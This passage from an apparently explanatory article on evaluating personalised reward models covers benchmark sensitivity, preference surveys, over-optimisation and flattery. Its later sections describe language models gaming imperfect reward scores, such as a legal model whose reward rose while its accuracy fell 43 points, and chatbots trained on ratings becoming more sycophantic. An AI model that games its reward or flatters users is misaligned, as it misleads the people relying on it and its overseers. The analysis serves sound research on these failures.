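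A scorer could choose correctly here without knowing anything about the student, because only the preferred response really answers the question. Ma and colleagues acknowledge such overlap between personal and general preferences, and it also appears in their human ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, preferred responses averaged 4.84 to 4.93 for covering the user's list, and the others averaged 1.44 to 1.49. But the preferred responses were also more helpful in general, at 4.89 to 4.97 against 4.30 to 4.55. Style may provide another clue, since a classifier that only counted words such as "the" and "of" identified the preferred kind of response with up to 65.0% accuracy.

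The paper's headline result is 75.94% accuracy for the best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash. This figure covers one subject area, lifestyle and personal development, and the model was given no information about the user. With the user's profile and list, its accuracy rises to 99.09%. This shows that the model can apply a stated preference, though an unstated one is hard to guess. The 99.09% may be somewhat inflated, because the same model wrote the responses from those lists.

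The scalar models, also given no information about the user, scored between 48.50% and 74.95%. Adding the user's past posts generally made reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned the posts into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level. Reward models thus seem to benefit more from a short list of criteria than from the posts themselves.

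### Sensitivity to wording

Yu and colleagues tested different principles on the hard part of RM-Bench, where a correct, concise response is compared with a wrong but detailed one. Accuracy was lower with the principle "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" than with the vaguer "Good responses are preferred". It was highest when the principle included a rule for conflicts between attributes, for example that a correct and concise response always beats an incorrect and detailed one. A request to be "creative and concise" is ambiguous in the same way, so a researcher who scores responses against it should specify which attribute comes first.

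The experiment also included principles that gave length at least as much weight as accuracy. RM-Bench measures only correctness, so lower accuracy under those principles isn't a failure. Yu and colleagues did not test small changes in phrasing that preserve meaning.

A principle's wording may affect a reward model's score in ways unrelated to its meaning. Wang and colleagues gave their scalar model the principle "ethical compliance" for the reasoning questions in JudgeBench, another benchmark, and it scored 74.5%. With "accuracy of information", which describes the task much better, it scored 69.4%. The category has only about a hundred pairs, so the gap is about five pairs and could be chance. But if researchers pick a principle because it gives the best benchmark result, that result will overstate how well the model applies principles.

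RMGAP measures this sensitivity directly by phrasing each request in three ways. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model that ranks all four responses at once, picked the best response about as often as the best scalar model did. But it gave the same ranking for all three phrasings in only 16.34% of cases, compared with 58% for the scalar model. Some of this instability may come from the order of the responses, which Zhou and Li shuffled before each ranking.

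The order of the responses also affects RewardAnything's choices. In Wang and colleagues' test on JudgeBench, it chose the better response in 77.1% of pairs when that response came first and 65.1% when it came second.

### Speed and cost

Wang and colleagues' scalar model takes less than 0.1 seconds per comparison, while the generative models they tested take more than 10. The main results in the Amulet paper required about 515,000 scores. One machine could produce them in about 14 hours at 0.1 seconds each, but would need about 60 days at 10 seconds each. A team could divide the work among many machines.

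RewardAnything grades a whole list of responses in one call, whereas comparing ten responses two at a time takes 45 calls. But a response's grade may depend on the others in the list, so a later team can't simply add its own method to an older comparison.

### Whether benchmark scores predict better responses

A useful benchmark should identify the reward models that are best at selecting responses and training language models. There is little evidence that these four benchmarks do so. Zhou and Li did not test whether RMGAP does.

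In one experiment, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B using RewardAnything and a single principle, that the model should refuse harmful requests gently and answer harmless ones. The trained model refused harmless requests slightly less often than a version trained with a Skywork reward model, and GPT-4.1 preferred its writing. This shows that a written principle can guide training, but a comparison of two reward models isn't enough to show whether a higher RABench score generally leads to better responses.

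In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the reward model with the lower PrincipleBench score produced the better language model. They trained Qwen3-32B once with their generative reward model, which scored 83.8% on PrincipleBench, and once with their Bradley–Terry model, which scored 89.5%. On Arena Hard v2, a test with many programming and maths questions, the version trained with the generative model scored 55.6, the version trained with the Bradley–Terry model scored 47.5, and the original scored 44.0. RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which mostly test correctness, had ranked the generative reward model higher. PrincipleBench might still predict improvements in style, which Arena Hard v2 hardly measures.

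Ma and colleagues ran the most direct test. They had six scalar reward models each select the best of 16 responses from a small language model, and an LLM judge graded the selected responses against the user's list. They also used each reward model to train the language model. Reward models with higher accuracy on Personalized RewardBench tended to produce better results, but the rank correlations were only 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training. With six models, a correlation would have to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

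The reward model InternLM2-7B came first on the benchmark and in both practical tests. But the smallest model in the same family, with 1.8 billion parameters, had the lowest benchmark accuracy (54.4% on average) and still came second in both practical tests. After training with two of the other reward models, the language model met users' criteria less well than it had before any training.

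## From a higher score to a better match for the user

Researchers who report a higher score for "concise" usually go on to claim that the new responses suit the user better. That step relies on four premises:

1. The score tracks the attribute, so a higher score means a more concise response.
2. The stated attribute expresses what the user wants.
3. The change cost the user nothing else of value.
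4. The researchers did not optimise the responses for the same score that they report.

If one of these fails, the responses may still suit the user better, but the score is no longer good evidence that they do.

### Whether the score tracks the attribute

Researchers can check the first premise by editing one attribute at a time or by running a swap test, but neither method determines whose idea of the attribute the score should track. For example, a response may contain many facts and still not seem factual to its reader.

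Researchers can compare the two using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated how important certain attributes of AI responses were to them, from 0 to 100. They then held up to seven conversations. In each, up to four language models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Afterwards, participants rated how well their preferred answer did on seven attributes, such as being "creative and inspiring". *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of these responses, which 21 models wrote for 1,396 participants.

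The researchers chose a text proxy for each of the seven attributes, which is a feature that a program computes from the text. For "factual and informative", the proxy counts numbers and capitalised words per 100 words. For "creative and inspiring", it measures how varied the vocabulary is. They also computed five features that the survey didn't cover, including length, lists and headings, and refusal language.

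Most proxies were only weakly related to participants' impressions. Participants found their preferred answers hardly more factual when those answers contained more numbers and names than the alternatives (a standardised association of 0.01), and only slightly more factual when they were longer (0.09). A score can therefore measure a property of the text accurately without measuring what readers mean by the attribute's name. A reward model trained on people's ratings should match their impressions more closely, but it may then rate long answers as more factual because of their length, as the participants seem to have done.

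### What people say they want and what they reward

Of the features Chen and colleagues measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. Among responses to the same prompt, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, holding the other features, the language model and the position on the screen constant. Relevance to the prompt came next, at 3.69 points. These associations don't prove that length itself raised the ratings. The models in PRISM were instructed to keep answers under 50 words, so the result is little evidence about answers several pages long.

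To test whether stated priorities predict ratings, the researchers let the effect of each proxy differ between participants:

effect of proxy k for participant i = β_k + γ_k · S_ik

Here β_k is the average effect, and S_ik is how important participant i considered attribute k compared with the other six. If people reward what they say they value, γ_k should be positive. Its average over the seven attributes was 0.09 with a standard error of 0.08, which isn't clearly different from zero.

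People may have little insight into their own preferences, or the proxies may be poor measures of the attributes. To find out which, Chen and colleagues built a second measure from perceived attributes. For each language model, they averaged half of the participants' ratings of how well its preferred answers did on an attribute, then applied these averages to the other half. With this measure, the average γ was 0.93, meaning that people who gave an attribute high priority tended to favour models that others saw as strong on it. When the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong attribute, the average was −0.06.

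Stated priorities therefore help predict what people reward, but the effect is less than one point on a 100-point scale. The measure also describes a language model's general reputation, whereas a reward model has to score single responses. Language models with a good reputation for one attribute usually had a good reputation for the others (mean correlation 0.92), though priorities still had an effect after the researchers removed this shared component.

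Specific requests were more informative about length. Text rules found requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer ones from 24%. For each participant, Chen and colleagues took the share of other conversations with a request for shorter answers and subtracted the share with a request for longer ones. Each standard deviation increase in this difference lowered the effect of length by 0.78 points. The effect is 6.16 points lower for someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations than for someone who made no requests. Since the average effect is 5.56 points, even the people who asked for shorter answers most often would be roughly indifferent to length, according to the model. The rules missed about four in five requests, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

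A request to "be concise" at the end of a question applies to that question, while the PRISM survey asked about AI responses in general. This difference is a good defense of the scores when a real user typed the request, but not in experiments like the one on Amulet, where the researchers added "concise" and "creative" to thousands of questions themselves. Those scores can show that the responses follow an instruction, but no user had asked for concise or creative answers.

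### When preferences depend on the question

A chatbot that saves a preference in a profile applies it to questions the user hadn't thought of, which can go wrong. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, describe an annotator who compared summaries of Reddit posts. The annotator chose the longer, more detailed summary for a post about a relationship, but the shorter one for a post about a visit from the writer's father. A profile with the entry "prefers concise" would be wrong about the first post.

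The example is weaker evidence than it looks because the summaries also differ in content. The short summary that lost mentions only a break-up and not knowing what to do, so the annotator may have preferred the other one for its additional facts rather than its length.

The EXACT method picks three attributes from a list of 42 for each of a user's past choices. For a new prompt, it reuses the attributes from the most similar past prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B, in 65.1% of held-out pairs this shifted the language model towards the summary that the annotator had chosen, compared with 57.4% when the same three attributes were used for every prompt. Part of this gap could be because that single set came from whichever past choice it fitted best, so it may have described the user poorly.

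### Taste in creative writing

Creative writing makes it harder to predict a reader's choice from a stated preference, because readers disagree so much. For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 readers about their reading habits and the qualities they value, such as an original style. Each reader then chose one 150-word text from each of 100 pairs. Readers who saw the same pairs barely agreed (an average κ of 0.14). Judgments may also differ with expertise. In *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), a computer analysis of readers' judgments put most general readers in one group and most literary experts in another.

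The best method based on the survey answers predicted 62.4% of the readers' choices on new pairs. A model trained on one reader's choices reached 75.8%, which suggests that past choices predict new ones much better than stated tastes do.

But the 75.8% is probably too high. Chung and colleagues tested each model on ten held-out pairs after each of ten rounds of training, and kept the best result. If ten scorers guessed at random on ten pairs, the best of them would get about 74% right on average. Results from successive rounds are more alike than independent guesses, so the inflation is smaller, but it could still be large. Logistic regression on a reader's own choices, which involved no such selection, reached about 62.4%. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 61.4% with only the survey answers and no training. Stated tastes may be about as informative as a simple model of past choices, and neither predicts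 a reader's next choice well.

### Whether personalisation helps the person

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later and let them talk to four chatbots without telling them which was which. The chatbots were Llama 3.1 8B as released, one trained on everyone's PRISM choices, one trained the same way but also adapted to the participant's own choices, and one with a description of the participant in its prompt.

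| Chatbot | Rating compared with the original (0–100 scale) | Average length of first response (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 306 |
| Trained on everyone's choices | +4.33 | 355 |
| Adapted to the participant | +5.78 | 355 |
| Description in the prompt | −3.61 | 262 |

Adapting the model to the individual added 1.46 points, about a quarter of the total gain. The rest came from learning what PRISM participants like in general.

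Response length partly explains the poor result for descriptions. Each additional 100 characters in the first response multiplied the odds that the participant would pick it by 1.57, and this chatbot wrote the shortest responses. In addition, some of its prompts contained only demographic details. Outdated preferences are a less likely explanation, because 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 still reflected their preferences.

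Prediction experiments support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues' model of everyone's ratings ordered 65.8% of held-out response pairs correctly. Adding a participant's stated priorities did not detectably improve this accuracy, and adding their written comments raised it by 0.13 percentage points. A better model of everyone's ratings, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points.

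Participants differed in how much length affected their preferences. On a common scale, the average effect of length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between participants. If these effects follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants prefer shorter responses. But Chen and colleagues couldn't reliably identify those people from a median of six conversations per participant. A higher average score for length could then coincide with a better match for most users and a worse one for that minority.

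Some researchers avoid the cost of recruiting users by having a language model play them, as GPT-4o did in the T-POP experiments. Kirk and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o each participant's profile and actual conversations. GPT-4o reproduced the overall popularity of the four chatbots almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99), but it picked the participant's own favourite only 40.1% of the time. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the participants' own ratings identified the chatbot they had ranked first 68.8% of the time. A simulated user can therefore help show what people like on average, but it is weak evidence of what a particular person likes.

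### What else the change may have cost

A score for one attribute doesn't measure losses in another. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model for legal questions whose accuracy fell by 43 percentage points as its training reward rose. Of 320 held-out questions, 141 went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. Meanwhile, the answers grew by an average of 86 words and gained citations and legal jargon, and a score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98. If a user had asked for answers in the style of a lawyer, that score alone would have made the training look like a success.

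Other losses show up only when responses are compared. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) warns that too much optimisation can lead a model to repeat nearly identical sentences that earn a high reward. This matters especially for creativity. Ten users who ask for a surprising story might each get the same twist, and a scorer that evaluates each story separately would still reward all ten.

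However, some losses are part of what the user asked for. Someone who wants a short answer accepts that it will leave out some detail, so the premise is too strict if it forbids any loss. It should rule out only losses that outweigh the gain. Suppose a user's overall satisfaction is the sum of match and quality, and a new method raises match from 0.5 to 0.8. Satisfaction rises from 1.4 to 1.5 if quality falls from 0.9 to 0.7, but drops to 1.3 if quality falls to 0.5. The match score is 0.8 in both cases, so researchers need to measure quality separately on the same responses.

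### When the score is also the target

Suppose a program generates 16 responses, keeps the one with the highest match score and reports that score. Even if the scorer has no bias, the reported gain will be too large, because the program selects responses that the scorer overrated as well as responses that match well.

In a simple case, the score is the true match plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 scores is then on average 2.50 points above the mean, but half of that gain is a better match and half is error. A second scorer whose errors are unrelated to the first one's would show the true gain of about 1.25 points.

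In this example, the selected response is still better than a typical one. Over-optimisation is more serious. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the point at which raising the score makes the true reward fall. In the classic demonstration, a 2023 experiment, Gao and colleagues used one reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people and optimised a language model against a second, imperfect one. They used the KL divergence K, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to track how far the language model's outputs had moved from where they started. The gold reward first rose in proportion to √K and then declined, even though the imperfect reward model's score kept rising.

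A simple curve with this shape is

gold reward = α√K − βK,

which peaks at √K = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold reward peaks at 2.5 when √K is 5, and by the time √K reaches 10 the whole gain is gone. Someone who sees only the optimised score can't tell on which side of the peak a language model is.

According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, show a similar decline. Updating a reward model with new human feedback slows the decline, but each update helps less than the one before.

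The decline can also start early. In *Better Call Reward*, the training reward rose from −0.350 at step 15 to −0.088 at step 45 of 476, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. K was still below 0.01.

Optimising an imperfect score doesn't always do harm, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that equals the true reward plus a constant. The rankings stay correct, so picking the highest-scoring response can't make things worse. The paper also cites work from 2025 in which true quality could rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on conditions. The danger comes from errors that favour particular kinds of response, such as long ones, because optimisation produces more of whatever the scorer overrates.

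Researchers can watch for this by comparing the score with independent judgments throughout training. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking whether the score still ranks new outputs in the same order as an independent measure of quality. If that agreement weakens while the average score rises, the score has become weaker evidence of a better match for the user. Combining reward models also helps, but according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), it leaves some blind spots that a language model can exploit.

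### Whether accurate scorers give better personalised responses

Reward models for individual users may be especially easy to exploit, because they learn from little feedback, as *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether the more accurate ones at least produce better responses. They used reward models to guide a language model while it was writing. At each step, the language model picks the token v with the highest value of

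log π(v) + λ · r(v),

where π(v) is the probability the language model gives to v, r(v) is the reward model's score for the text so far with v added, and λ sets how much the reward counts.

Their main test has an unusual advantage, because it compares the output with something the user really wrote. The language model reads the abstract of a researcher's paper and suggests a title, and the team measures how many words the suggestion has in common with the real title. They also asked each reward model how often it preferred the titles it had guided to unguided ones. These are the results for a language model with 7 billion parameters:

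| Guide | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Wins by its own score | Word overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.5 |
| GenARM (everyone's choices) | 83.9% | 99.8% | 45.2 |
| Global RM (everyone's choices) | 85.0% | 99.9% | 46.0 |
| Global RM-v2 (everyone's choices) | 84.7% | 84.4% | 38.9 |
| LoRE (personal) | 65.6% | 73.7% | 46.0 |
| MPU-Avg (personal) | 67.3% | 69.9% | 45.9 |
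| The user's own examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

GenARM scored its own titles above unguided ones almost every time, although its titles were no closer to the real ones. Global RM and LoRE differ by 19 points in accuracy but produced equally good titles. Putting some of the user's earlier choices in the prompt worked better than using any reward model.

Word overlap is a rough measure, since an author might like a title that shares no words with the original. The accuracy figures may not reflect personal taste either. In each pair, the rejected title belongs to another paper on a similar topic, so a reward model can often pick the right title from the topic alone. To guide each token, the reward model must also score unfinished text, which is harder than scoring a complete response. The results are therefore stronger evidence against judging a method by the score that guided it than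 against using reward models to score finished responses.

Using summaries of Reddit posts, Rezk and colleagues compared each reward model's accuracy with how well the combined formula ranked the same kind of pairs. The rank correlation was only 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. For training on general preferences, however, *Elephant in the Room* (2024) found that better reward models led to better language models. Accuracy may matter more there because the reward model has plenty of data and doesn't have to detect small differences between users.

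### A request for flattery

Suppose a user shares a business plan and asks the chatbot to flatter them. A response that calls the plan brilliant follows the request, so it should get a high match score, as Amulet's "sycophantic" answers did. Even if the score is accurate and the user wants the praise, the score isn't evidence that the chatbot behaved well, because it doesn't measure whether the praise was true or what the user will do with it.

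A request for flattery can be harmless, for example if the user wants a comic toast or knows the praise is a game. The risk is greater when the user relies on the chatbot's opinion or never asked for flattery. EXACT's list of 42 attributes includes "Sycophant". If a user has tended to choose flattering answers, EXACT can add that word to later prompts even though the user didn't ask for it.

People tend to give flattering chatbots higher ratings in short tests. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the PRISM-X conversations for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10, counting excessive agreement and unwarranted praise. The chatbots trained on people's choices scored 0.50 points higher on this scale than the others. Participants' ratings were 2.25 points higher for each additional point of sycophancy, holding length and three other traits constant. At that rate, the extra sycophancy would account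 for about one rating point. Specific, tailored content had a stronger association with ratings (4.88), so flattery was not the main thing people liked. The sessions lasted under an hour on average, too short to show whether flattery harms people later.

A separate test could show whether a chatbot can flatter without misleading. Researchers could plant a serious flaw in the business plan, such as costs that exceed expected revenue, and compare how often responses mention it when the user asks for flattery and when they don't. A warm response that still points out the flaw gives the user both the tone they asked for and the information they need.
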